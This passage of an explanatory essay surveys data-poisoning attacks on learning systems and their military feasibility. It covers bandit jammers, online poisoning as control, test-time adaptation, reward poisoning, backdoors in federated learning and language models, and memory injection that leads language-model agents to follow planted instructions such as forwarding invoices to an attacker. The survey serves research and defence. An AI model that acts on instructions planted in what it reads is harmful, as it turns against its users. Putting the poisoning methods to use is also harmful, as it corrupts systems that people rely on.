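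The attack also works on real data. In an earlier version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010) trained a detector on 250 requests to a web server and tried to make it accept 20 types of real attack software. They succeeded each time after replacing at most about 88 requests, or 35% of the initial number. In these experiments, the attacker had full control of the incoming data and exact knowledge of the detector. Kloft and Laskov defend the second assumption by pointing out that an attacker who can watch the same traffic can train a close copy of the detector.

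### Hiding a jammer's successes

An enemy can also mislead a learning system by interfering with the evidence the system uses to evaluate its actions, without supplying false examples. For example, a learning jammer might have two techniques: A, which disrupts the enemy's radar 80% of the time, and B, which disrupts it 30% of the time. The jammer tries both, uses the radar's behaviour to estimate whether each attempt worked, and increasingly chooses the technique with the better record.

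The enemy makes the radar act as if it were unaffected after three quarters of A's successes. A now appears to work only 20% of the time and B still 30%, so the jammer settles on B. The jammer's true success rate falls from 80% to 30%, though B looks like the right choice in its records.

The enemy must hide more than 62.5% of A's successes to make A appear worse than B. He gets the whole benefit once he passes that threshold and none before it. If he hides only half, for example, A still appears to work 40% of the time and the jammer keeps using it.

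Once the jammer has switched, the enemy needs to hide fewer successes to keep it deceived. Suppose the jammer uses its new main technique 95% of the time and tries A the other 5%, in case conditions have changed. In 1,000 attempts it uses A only 50 times and succeeds 40 times, so the enemy has to hide 30 of those successes. The jammer disrupts the radar 325 times, compared with 775 if A had been its main technique. Hiding 30 successes therefore prevents 450 disruptions, or 15 for each success hidden.

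How quickly the manipulation works also depends on how much weight the jammer gives to older results. Suppose it had recorded 80 successes in 100 uses of A before the manipulation began. If it weights all results equally, it would take about 500 more uses under manipulation to bring A's average down to B's. If it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, about 18 uses are enough. A jammer built to keep up with a radar that changes within one flight would need to give recent results more weight in this way.

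Researchers call this type of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives the usual test of a successful attack: the learner must choose the attacker's preferred option in almost every round, while the total change to the rewards must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The attack on the jammer just described fails this test because the jammer keeps trying A at a steady 5%, so the enemy has to keep altering the rewards. Standard bandit algorithms explore less as they become more certain, and *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* shows that the total change needed to attack them grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million would then roughly double the total change needed.

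Those algorithms assume that each option's odds stay fixed. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that switching to an algorithm that tolerates rewards chosen by an opponent doesn't solve the problem. The proof covers any "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average result eventually matches that of the best single option. The attacker changes the rewards so that his chosen option appears to be the best, and the algorithm learns to choose it because of that guarantee. A better learning algorithm finds the attacker's option more dependably, since it learns only from the falsified rewards.

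Communications engineers have proposed using this kind of deception to defend against attackers that learn. *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi, 2018) considers a jammer that learns when to transmit by listening for acknowledgements, the short messages that confirm a successful transmission. The transmitter deliberately makes a few wrong decisions about when to send, so the jammer trains on misleading data and predicts badly. The transmitter misses a few chances to send but gets more messages through overall. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) applies a similar idea to an adversary who is learning how best to attack a machine. The defender adds a signal to the machine's inputs, designed so that the adversary's learning converges on a less effective attack that the defender chose in advance.

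### Poisoning as a control problem

In these examples the enemy's best move is easy to see. With a more complicated model, the enemy has to work out how much to alter each piece of data, knowing that every change affects what later changes can achieve. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treated this as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a changing system such as an aircraft. An autopilot measures the aircraft's state and adjusts the controls, while gusts it can't predict disturb the flight. In a data poisoning attack, the state is the victim's current model together with the next piece of data, and the control is the altered data that the enemy passes on. The data still to come are unpredictable, like the gusts.

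At each step, the attacker adds up two quantities, the model's distance from what he wants and the amount he altered the data. He tries to minimise the total over time, giving later steps slightly less weight. Only the first quantity depends on his aim. To steer the model to a chosen target, he uses its distance from that target. To degrade it generally, he makes the quantity fall as the model moves away from a good one. To plant a backdoor, he uses the model's error on special examples, measured against the outputs he wants.

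Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who sees only the data that has already arrived, whereas earlier work, including Wang and Chaudhuri's, assumed that he knew the whole data stream in advance. He uses the past data to predict a plausible continuation of the stream, plans a series of alterations, makes the first one, and plans again when the next item arrives. They also tested an attacker who learns a policy before the attack begins by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error on simulated data.

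Their first experiment used a victim that sorts numbers into two groups and keeps a moving centre for each. The data came from two clusters around −1 and +1, and the centres started at −2 and +2. Left alone, they moved to the true positions. The attacker wanted them to go the other way, to −3 and +3. The costs after 500 steps were:

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3,643 |
| Greedy (minimises only the current step's cost) | 3,372 |
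| Plans ahead | 1,265 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

The planner did less than 1% worse for not knowing the future. The greedy attacker did little better than doing nothing. With a learning rate of 0.01, a single item hardly moves the centres, so the immediate gain from a large alteration never seemed to justify making it. The planner made large alterations early, drove the centres to their targets, and then needed only small ones to hold them there.

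Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in ten further tests using real data on subjects such as banknotes, breast cancer and handwritten digits. In several of them, the planner's running total rose above that of doing nothing in the first 50 steps, then fell well below it. In the seven tests where the planner had enough computing time to look 80 steps ahead, it matched the attacker who knew the future. In the other three, it could look only 20 steps ahead, and reinforcement learning did better than the planner.

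They also proved that an attacker loses little by estimating the data's distribution instead of knowing it, provided the estimate is good. At the discount rate used in the experiments, this theorem guarantees nothing unless the estimate is within about 1% of the truth, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. But the experiments used small models with at most 30 input features, and the attacker could see the victim's model at every step and alter every item before it arrived. An enemy who could only send lorries past a sensor would have far less access.

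### Later versions of the control view

An attacker has to take into account that a change to the model persists, but may not need to plan a long sequence of moves. In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) studied attackers who altered labels. Their greedy attacker looked only one training step ahead, but gave extra weight to that step's effect on the model because the effect would last. With this weight properly set, it did almost as well as an attacker who knew all the future data. This result is compatible with the 2019 one, in which a greedy attacker did poorly, suggesting that a successful attack needs sophisticated planning.

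Margiotta and colleagues also worked out where a simple linear model ends up under constant attack. Let C be the penalty the attacker assigns to altering labels, so a low C means a strong attack. When the model learns from large batches, it settles a fraction 1/(1 + C) of the way from the truth to the attacker's target. If the target gives the opposite label for every input, accuracy drops suddenly at the halfway point. The model labels every input correctly at 49% of the way and incorrectly at 51%. Smaller batches make the drop more gradual, but accuracy also fell sharply in their tests on real images. An owner who monitors only accuracy could see very little change until the model is close to collapse.

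Smaller batches also made the greedy attack stronger. At C = 1, a model that updates after every example ends up 75% of the way to the attacker's target, compared with about 55% for batches of ten and 50% for very large ones. The attacker's standard method applies one alteration to a whole batch, so it can tailor the alteration to each example only when the batch contains a single example. Larger batches are only a limited obstacle, because an attacker who has time to tailor every label can reach 75% at any batch size. Losing access to most of the data hurts him more. If he can alter only a tenth of the labels in each large batch, as when he has captured one unit in ten of a fleet, the model moves only about 9% of the way, assuming he doesn't make his alterations stronger to compensate.

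*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) keeps the control formulation but gives the attacker a fixed chance of supplying each data point and lets him watch the model and adapt. It calculates an upper limit on the average damage such an attacker can do, whatever his strategy, much as v·r/(1 − v) limits the shift of the simple detector. The method can compute this limit for learners that estimate an average and for simple linear classifiers, and the paper leaves more complex models to future work.

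*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) treats the contest as a game in which both the attacker and the learner choose strategies. It describes an attacker by how often he poisons the data, how strongly he poisons it each time, and whether his changes include a systematic shift. In those terms, the enemy who drags the simple detector makes frequent, small changes in the same direction. The jammer's enemy also shifts the evidence in one direction, but he doesn't have to act as often once the jammer has switched to B.

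## How well have such attacks worked?

Attacks on learning systems have often worked in the laboratory, but the damage depends heavily on the model attacked. In one set of experiments, the same attack more than tripled one adaptive model's error rate but barely affected another model doing the same job. Nearly all the evidence comes from standard research datasets and simulations. Outside the laboratory, people have tried to mislead spam filters and a chatbot, though it isn't clear that learning caused the chatbot's failure.

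### Test-time adaptation

Models that adapt to unlabelled inputs often train on their own guesses. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested seven adaptation methods on small pictures of ten kinds of object, with added noise, blur or simulated weather. The attacker supplied half the pictures, and the researchers counted errors on the other half. He knew the model's original weights but could not see its later versions or anyone else's pictures. To track the changes, he trained a copy of the original model to imitate the answers he received for his own pictures.

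The weakest method, TENT, adjusts a small set of parameters to make the model's outputs more confident. The attacker altered his pictures so that the model gave almost no probability to the correct answer and divided the rest evenly among the wrong ones. Such uncertain outputs cause large updates, and making them more confident strengthens a wrong answer.

| Method | Error without an attack | Highest error under attack |
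|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 34.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |

A frozen model got 43.8% of the same kind of pictures wrong. The attack therefore made TENT much worse than the frozen model, while CoTTA and ROID kept nearly all the benefit of adapting. CoTTA relies on a slow-moving average of its recent versions, and ROID keeps mixing the original model back in. On a harder set of photographs, the frozen model's error was 82%, and all four adaptive methods did better than that even under the strongest attack. A poisoned learner can still be more accurate than a frozen model if conditions have changed enough.

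The attacker had generous limits. He could supply half the data and alter each pixel by up to 30% of its range, a change that would usually be visible. He also aimed to cause as many errors as possible, whereas an enemy trying to hide one armoured column would care little about overall accuracy.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, studied a more selective attacker, who wanted the model to give a chosen wrong answer only when a picture carried a trigger, such as a small patch. The attacker knew the original model but not how it adapted, and changed each pixel of his own pictures by at most about 6% of its range. Across three datasets and five adaptation methods, the model gave the chosen answer for 67% to 97% of the pictures with the trigger, compared with less than 4% without an attack. The overall mix of answers stayed close to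 normal, so an owner watching for a sudden excess of one label would probably not have noticed the attack.

This attack works only if the attacker's pictures and the pictures with the trigger arrive in the same batch. If a road sensor adapted after every fifty vehicles, the enemy's doctored vehicles would have to pass in the same group of fifty as the armoured vehicle with the trigger. The experiments therefore don't show that the attack can create a lasting backdoor.

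### Continual learning

Poisoning one task can damage a model's performance well beyond that task when the model learns tasks one after another. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025), a model learned 100 kinds of object in six stages. The attacker had access to only one stage's data and no access to the model. The attacker applied an ordinary image effect, such as blur, to every picture of half the objects in that stage, or about 5% of all the training data. The attack lowered final accuracy over all 100 kinds from 48.8% to 39.9%. It also lowered accuracy on objects the model learned afterward, from clean pictures, from 69.7% to 62.3%.

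Pawlak and colleagues suggest that the model learns to tell the objects apart by whether the picture is blurred and neglects their real differences. Blurring every object in the stage required twice as many poisoned pictures but did only slightly more damage overall, and much less damage to later learning.

The attacker has to blur almost every picture of the chosen objects. Blurring only 80% of them had a much weaker effect, presumably because the model could still learn from the clean pictures what the objects looked like. An enemy who tried this on the road sensor by driving one type of vehicle past in smoke would have to use smoke nearly every time.

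The same poison did less harm when Pawlak and colleagues trained a model on all 100 objects at once. Accuracy still fell sharply on the poisoned objects but hardly changed on the others. This favours periodic retraining on a full archive over updating a model with only the newest data. Their attack worked best on a method that kept no old examples, and they found that storing some largely counters the attack. The stored examples in their experiments were always clean, but an owner in the field could not assume that.

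An attacker can also block learning that hasn't happened yet. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, taught models ten kinds of picture one at a time. Their simplest attack gave every picture in one stage the label of a later stage, so that a model learned handwritten 2s as 9s before it was trained on any real 9s. Accuracy on the later kind fell by up to 62 percentage points for handwritten digits and up to 40 for pictures of objects. The attacker didn't need to know anything about the model, but had to replace every label in a stage and know a label that the owners would use later.

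Subtler attacks on later stages mostly failed. Kluss and Bunzel used a copy of the model to make small changes to pictures in one stage, hoping to reduce accuracy on the next, but that accuracy often stayed about the same and sometimes rose. The changes worked well only when the attacker made them in the targeted stage itself, where they reduced accuracy on clean test pictures to nearly zero.

Owners may not notice either kind of damage in time. Pawlak and colleagues point out that people usually test a new stage on a portion of its own data. If an attacker has poisoned the whole stage, that portion contains the same blur, so the model scores well on it.

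### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learners get their feedback as numerical rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical test that predicts, from the structure of a task, whether an attacker can make a learner adopt a behaviour of his choice by falsifying its rewards, without having to falsify them forever.

The attacker must make his chosen behaviour look best without changing the rewards for that behaviour. If he can, the learner adopts it and the attacker has little left to falsify. The enemy met this condition when he hid the jammer's successes with technique A and left its results with technique B unchanged.

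An attacker can't always meet this condition. Suppose that A uses twice as much power as B, and the jammer's software assumes that success rises in proportion to power. The software estimates a single number, the success per unit of power, so its estimate of A's success rate is always twice its estimate of B's. Hiding A's successes lowers both estimates but never makes B look better than A. This crude assumption protects the software from the attack, but it could also lead the jammer to wrong conclusions when nobody is interfering.

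Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried their test on three simulated control tasks. The attacker aimed to make a running robot run backwards, a car climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum stop at a right angle instead of upright. For each task, the researchers built 100 versions that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 as robust, each with its own simplified mathematical description of the task. A run could last up to 20,000 attempts at the task.

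| Task | Attack succeeded in "vulnerable" versions | Attack failed in "robust" versions |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test predicts vulnerability well, but attacks still succeeded on up to 12% of the versions rated robust. The results also don't show how many real tasks are vulnerable, because the researchers chose equal numbers of vulnerable and robust versions. Some versions of the same task were rated vulnerable and others robust, so a designer might be able to make a learner harder to attack by changing how it represents its surroundings.

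*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes an attack in a setting closer to electronic warfare, where a learning agent controls a radio network that shares its frequencies with other users. Whenever the agent has been doing well, the attacker shrinks its rewards or reverses their sign, so that it learns to avoid its best decisions. The attacker knows both the environment and the learning algorithm, and changes the reward directly. An enemy radar could influence a jammer's reward only through behaviour the jammer can observe.

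*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that adapt using a record of their recent actions and rewards. In its threat model, the attacker falsifies a fraction of the rewards while the agent is in use.

### Agents that store memories

The newest experiments concern language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks and keep notes for later. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with five memory systems on sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The attacker's only action was to add one piece of text to something the agent read during its first task. For example, the text might be a false statement that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address.

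With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the planted text changed behaviour in at least one later task in 15–46% of runs, depending on the memory system. When a second language model improved the text by rehearsing against the same type of memory, the range rose to 30–71%.

Getting the text into memory was usually easier than getting an agent to act on it. Four of the five systems stored some form of it in about 98% of runs or more, but an agent that later retrieved the plain version acted on it only about a quarter of the time or less. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) got assistants to store false memories about their users up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6, but these memories do no harm until the assistant uses them.

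The planted text could also spread. When an agent followed it, the memory system sometimes recorded that action as a new note, and both the text and the note could be retrieved in later tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes make an instruction look like an established requirement.

The attack was less effective when the memory already held about fifty ordinary conversations. The planted text then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with one memory system, but with another it still changed at least one task in 45% of runs. A headquarters assistant that has stored a year of genuine reports might therefore be safer than one set up last week, but it would still be vulnerable.

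These attacks combine two weaknesses. The first is that the agent obeys instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to read. This can happen without memory, and in the plain-text experiments it happened during the first task in 21% to 25% of runs. The second is that memory carries the instruction into later tasks, which would otherwise start afresh. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that agents which store and retrieve notes more aggressively are easier to exploit.

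Some attacks are less practical than they sound. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) criticises an earlier attack that needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that deletes duplicates would stop it.

### Fleets

A captured unit can do far more damage by sending a false model update than by recording false data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed this in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, first released in 2018. Their attacker enlarged his update so that it survived the averaging, and the server combined the updates without detecting the enlarged one. A single participant in a single round of training could give the shared model a backdoor that worked every time. An enemy who controlled one of two hundred road sensors might enlarge an update in the same way.

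Tomsett, Chan and Chakraborty, of IBM in Britain and the United States and the US Army Research Laboratory, expected coalition forces to learn together over poor communications links and with an enemy present. Their 2019 paper, *Model poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems*, investigates model poisoning when units exchange updates directly. Without a central server, no single point receives every update, so each unit has to judge what its neighbours send.

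*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes an attack on a fleet whose members learn together and also adapt individually to their own unlabelled inputs. This design would be attractive for sensors on different roads, but it has the weaknesses of both kinds of learning.

### Early experiments on data streams

In 2018, Wang and Chaudhuri ran some of the first systematic experiments on poisoning a stream of data. They used simple classifiers that learned from 400 examples, one at a time, on tasks such as telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 or spam from ordinary email. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance and could rewrite a limited number of examples. To study which examples the attacker chose, they allowed changes to 40 of the 400 digits or 80 of the 400 emails.

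They distinguished two settings. In the "semi-online" setting, only the model at the end of the stream matters, much as only the released version matters in periodic retraining. In the "fully-online" setting, the model is in use throughout, like the road sensor, and the attacker wants to cause errors the whole time. The semi-online learner was easier to attack. If its learning rate was constant, the attacker did best by changing examples near the end, when too little clean data remained to undo the damage. Against a fully-online learner, the attacker tended to start early. Attacks that took account of the order of the data did more harm than attacks that ignored it or simply reversed labels.

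Learners whose learning rate fell quickly were the most vulnerable, because their first few examples largely determined the result. A falling learning rate preserves what a system learned early, whether true or false. The anomaly detector that averages all its data also takes smaller steps over time, but this makes it harder to move because it had already collected honest data when the attack began.

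### A backdoor from 250 documents

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how much poisoned training data it takes to compromise a language model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents linking a trigger phrase to meaningless text. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when prompted with the phrase, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much data as the smallest. For the largest model, these documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data.

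All of this training took place before release, so the study is not evidence about online learning. It does show that an attacker's share of the data can be a poor measure of how dangerous the attack is. When an enemy tries to shift a detector's centre, honest data shifts it back, so his share of the data limits how far he can move it. A rare trigger phrase hardly appears in honest data, so little of that data corrects what the model learns about the phrase. The same could be true of an unusual mark on a vehicle's bonnet, but nobody has shown that 250 examples, or any other fixed number, would be enough to manipulate a system learning in the field.

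### Spam filters and Tay

Spam filters learn from messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, reported in 2018 that spammers regularly tried to skew Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These were clearly attacks on the filter's learning, but he did not say that they had succeeded.

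In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had already shown how such an attack could work without false labels, as with the hot-engined lorries. They tested SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are typical of spam. Their attacker sent messages packed with ordinary words, which the user correctly marked as spam. When the filter next retrained, it learned to treat ordinary words as suspicious. It then blocked so much legitimate mail that it became useless, even though the attacker had supplied only 1% of the training messages.

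Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous case but weaker evidence. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and other abusive messages. The company had built Tay from public data and material written by its staff, and advertised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not identify the vulnerability. Users had found that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to, which accounts for many of the worst messages and requires no learning. Other offensive replies were not simple repetition, so learning may have played a part, but Microsoft has not published enough detail to show whether it did.

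Language-model agents raise the same question. Torres and colleagues cite recent incidents of people manipulating Meta's customer support agents with false information. False information can mislead an agent within one conversation, so these incidents don't show that anyone has corrupted an agent's memory. Yang and colleagues cite a more relevant warning that Microsoft's security researchers published in February 2026 about people manipulating the memory of AI systems for profit.

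### What the attackers knew and controlled

None of the experiments that produced these figures used military data or hardware. The paper by Tomsett and colleagues is the closest to a military subject, but its abstract mentions no military dataset or equipment. The image experiments used standard research collections, mostly of small pictures, and the robots were simulated.

The attackers' advantages varied more:

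| Experiment | Knowledge of the learner | What the attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Original model | Half of all inputs |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Original model | His own inputs, in the same batch as the target |
| Pawlak and colleagues | None | About 5% of all training data, within one stage |
| Kluss and Bunzel, swapped labels | A label from a later stage | Every label in one stage |
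| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | Full, or estimated by watching | The rewards |
| Yang and colleagues, plain text | None | One text that the agent reads |
| Wang and Chaudhuri | Everything, including future data | A limited number of examples |

Older studies often assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and newer ones do so less often. Assuming that the attacker knows the original model is milder, and realistic if a supplier has built on a publicly available model or the enemy has captured a unit. Direct access to the data is harder to justify. Most of the attackers in these studies edited pixels, labels or rewards on a computer, whereas an enemy on a road has to produce the same effect with vehicles, paint and smoke.

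Su and colleagues measured how much such assumptions can matter. They tested a 2023 attack without the access it had relied on to the live model and other users' pictures, and it raised TENT's error only from 19.7% to 26.0%. Their own attack, designed to work without that access, raised it to 73.9%. CoTTA's averaged updates similarly weakened Nguyen and Nguyen's attack at first, cutting its success rate to about 13%. The rate recovered to about 41% after they added blurred, cropped and flipped versions of the attacker's pictures.

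## Could an enemy do this in a real war?

An enemy could probably manipulate a radar that adapts quickly to the signals around it. Drone fleets and headquarters software look harder to manipulate, partly because the enemy would struggle to see whether the attack was working. These judgements are based on how the systems operate, since nobody appears to have published a field trial. The best-known sceptical study tested attacks on models that do not learn while in use.

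### What the attacker needs

To succeed in the field, an attack has to meet five conditions. The enemy must get data to the learner, guess roughly how and when the learner updates, and make that data outweigh the honest data. The enemy also needs some sign of whether the attack is working, and the effect must last long enough to be used. The table gives a rough judgement of how hard these conditions would be to meet against three systems: a radar that adapts to interference, a drone fleet whose engineers retrain its model on the drones' footage, and a decision-support tool that stores incoming reports.

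| Condition | Adaptive radar | Drone fleet | Decision-support tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the learner | Easy | Fairly easy | Easy through open sources, hard through secret ones |
| Guessing how it updates | Moderate | Hard | Hard |
| Outweighing honest data | Easy at close range | Hard, except for rare vehicles | Hard, except on obscure subjects |
| Seeing whether it works | Moderate | Hard | Very hard |
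| Making the effect last | Hard | Moderate | Fairly easy |

A radar receives signals, so anyone with a transmitter in range can supply it with data. In a quiet part of the spectrum, most of the signals it receives may come from the enemy. The radar also transmits, so the enemy's receivers can pick up changes in its behaviour.

The enemy's main difficulty is making the effect last. Suppose the radar uses a detector like the one Kloft and Laskov analysed, which moves its centre 1% of the way towards each observation. If it still accepts genuine data, about 69 genuine observations undo half of any shift. If it moves 10% each time, seven are enough. A detector that learns quickly therefore also recovers quickly, so the enemy has to keep transmitting or finish the deception just as his aircraft arrive.

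The attacker doesn't need to know the update rule exactly. If he is unsure where the edge of the accepted region lies, he can place each point only half as far from the centre as the detector would allow. Each point then moves the centre half as far, so with no honest data the attack takes twice as many points. With honest data, the greatest shift he can achieve also halves, which could leave him short of his goal however long he continues.

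Drones film whatever is on the ground, including decoys. But the footage affects the model only if engineers select it for training, and even then it is mixed with the rest of the archive, which in Ukraine's case holds millions of annotated images. Decoys could have more effect on how the model identifies rare vehicles, because the archive has fewer images of them. If an archive has 1,000 images of a new missile launcher, adding 250 images of a decoy with the wrong proportions under the same label would make the decoy a fifth of the images with that label.

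An enemy who captures a drone gets a copy of its current model to experiment on. He probably can't learn from the drone which footage the engineers use or when they will release the next version. After a release, he would have to infer what had changed by observing which vehicles the drones attack, or capture another drone.

Decision-support tools take in data from many sources. The US military's Maven system draws on satellites, data brokers, the military's own drones and sensors, and social media, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. An enemy can post a false report on social media for almost no money, but needs a decoy on the ground to fool a satellite. Many true reports would contradict a false one about a major port, but there may be few about a minor bridge, so a false one could stay in the database for months. The enemy would rarely find out whether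 a false report had influenced anyone, because he would see only whether a strike happened, after analysts and commanders had made their own decisions.

### The sceptical case

The most detailed case for scepticism comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined US forces using AI to search for a valuable enemy asset. The AI analyses camera images, radar images and intercepted communications, combines the results, and passes detections to a person to confirm. The enemy tries to hide the asset. They can change its appearance or their own signals, but can't break into American computers.

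In one experiment, the RAND team tested how much an attacker needs to know about an image classifier to fool it. They trained a small classifier to 73% accuracy and then altered the test images. An attacker with an exact copy of the model cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker with only a substitute, built with different data and a different design, still cut it to 18%. Keeping the model secret therefore gave little protection, but these attackers could edit every pixel, which an enemy in the field can't do.

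For a more realistic test, the team drove a Jeep through rough country and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. With full knowledge of the detection models, they designed patterns to disrupt them. When they added the patterns to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. Printed patterns stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer capture them clearly. The team estimated that patterns would have to be at least the size of football fields to work at the distances from which military aircraft might watch.

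They also calculated that if a pattern fooled the software 99% of the time, the software would still identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Successive frames show nearly the same scene from nearly the same angle, so real errors would probably cluster and leave longer gaps between detections.

Corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that appear as bright spots on radar images, did better at first. In simulated images, placing one at the centre of each vehicle cut a standard detection score from 57% to 32%, though scattering them at random had no effect. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised the score back to 56%.

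Crude methods worked better than sophisticated ones against software that identifies speakers in intercepted speech. A specially computed distortion reduced the software's accuracy from 82% to 70%, while adding static reduced it to 56% and lowering the sampling rate of the recordings reduced it to 32%.

The RAND team concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge and may have to fool several kinds of sensor at once, and an enemy often has cheaper ways to hide.

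The team tested evasion of fixed models, not poisoning, and set aside decoys and computer intrusion. Their general warning about feasibility still applies to poisoning, but distance matters less. A printed pattern fails when the camera can't resolve it. An enemy who stages real events avoids much of this difficulty, because a real lorry still looks like a lorry from 400 feet.

The remedy they recommend could even help an enemy poison the model. They compare the contest to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the side that replaced defeated devices faster gained an advantage. They therefore want US forces to spot attacks quickly and retrain on the enemy's examples. This is good advice against evasion, but an enemy who expects the retraining can choose those examples. He could put reflectors on a few military vehicles, wait for the model to be retrained, and then put reflectors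 on milk lorries. If the model had learned to associate reflectors with military vehicles, it would raise false alarms. The RAND experiment didn't test for this.

Other sceptics expect an enemy to prefer ordinary hacking. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that cyber attacks on AI are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker has access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against "many (probably most)" adversarial attacks.

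The remaining question is whether a state could get access. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) describes Volt Typhoon, an extensive Chinese state-sponsored penetration of American networks that the US government formally warned about in May 2023. Volt Typhoon makes RAND's decision to exclude intrusion an important limit on its study, though it doesn't show that anyone has reached a weapon's training data. The RAND team point out that an intruder could also launch more destructive attacks, but poisoning would still appeal to one who wanted the damage to go unnoticed until a war began.

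### Why a state might manage it

A state can prepare for years, take captured equipment apart, and recruit someone who knows how a system learns. These advantages most help an attacker guess the update rule and rehearse the attack on a copy when the real system gives little feedback.

The number of possible targets is also growing. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that AI analysis of large amounts of data "opens the door to data corruption as a military strategy". They say the United States, Russia, China and Israel are using or adopting AI decision-support tools, and cite reports that Iran has used commercial models to find and target American bases. They also warn that the implications for civilian uses of data could be profound.

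*China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined what the Chinese military wants to buy. It found requests for decision-support tools, including some that use open-source data and others that help with targeting. The Chinese military sees such tools as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. But an inexperienced officer who relies on a tool may be less likely to notice when its data is wrong.

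Chinese military writers have also considered how to attack an opponent's AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), by Peter Singer and Tye Graham, describes a May 2025 proposal in the newspaper *PLA Daily* to attack data, algorithms and computing power together. Attacks on data include inserting corrupted examples and changing how vehicles appear to radar, cameras and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms include disrupting an AI's "reward" signals. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists data pollution and backdoors among possible methods.

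The exercises in this account used more familiar kinds of deception. At a training ground in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. AI-assisted targeting led the other side to fire on the decoys, which revealed its positions, and it lost more than half its fire units. This deception would have worked against frozen software. But the same equipment could stage events for a learning system. Defense One found Chinese companies selling inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts and devices that generate false target signals.

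Russia can draw on a doctrine called reflexive control, which Soviet strategists developed in the 1960s. Abbott (2026), in CIMSEC's *Information Warfare*, describes it as using deception, overload, distraction and similar tactics to make an opponent voluntarily choose a course that suits the manipulator. Hiding a jammer's successes manipulates a machine in much the same way.

Some American writers want their government to use poisoning. Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published at West Point, calls for covert operations against adversaries' AI and predicts similar attacks on American surveillance and targeting. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes polluting Chinese language models. Both are opinion pieces, so, like the Chinese articles, they are evidence of interest in poisoning but not of the ability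 to do it.

An enemy state could also plant a fault in peacetime that stays dormant until a crisis, as Hershkovitz (2026) warns in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. This is easiest if the victim then freezes the model, because later updates might remove the fault.

### The Channel Dash

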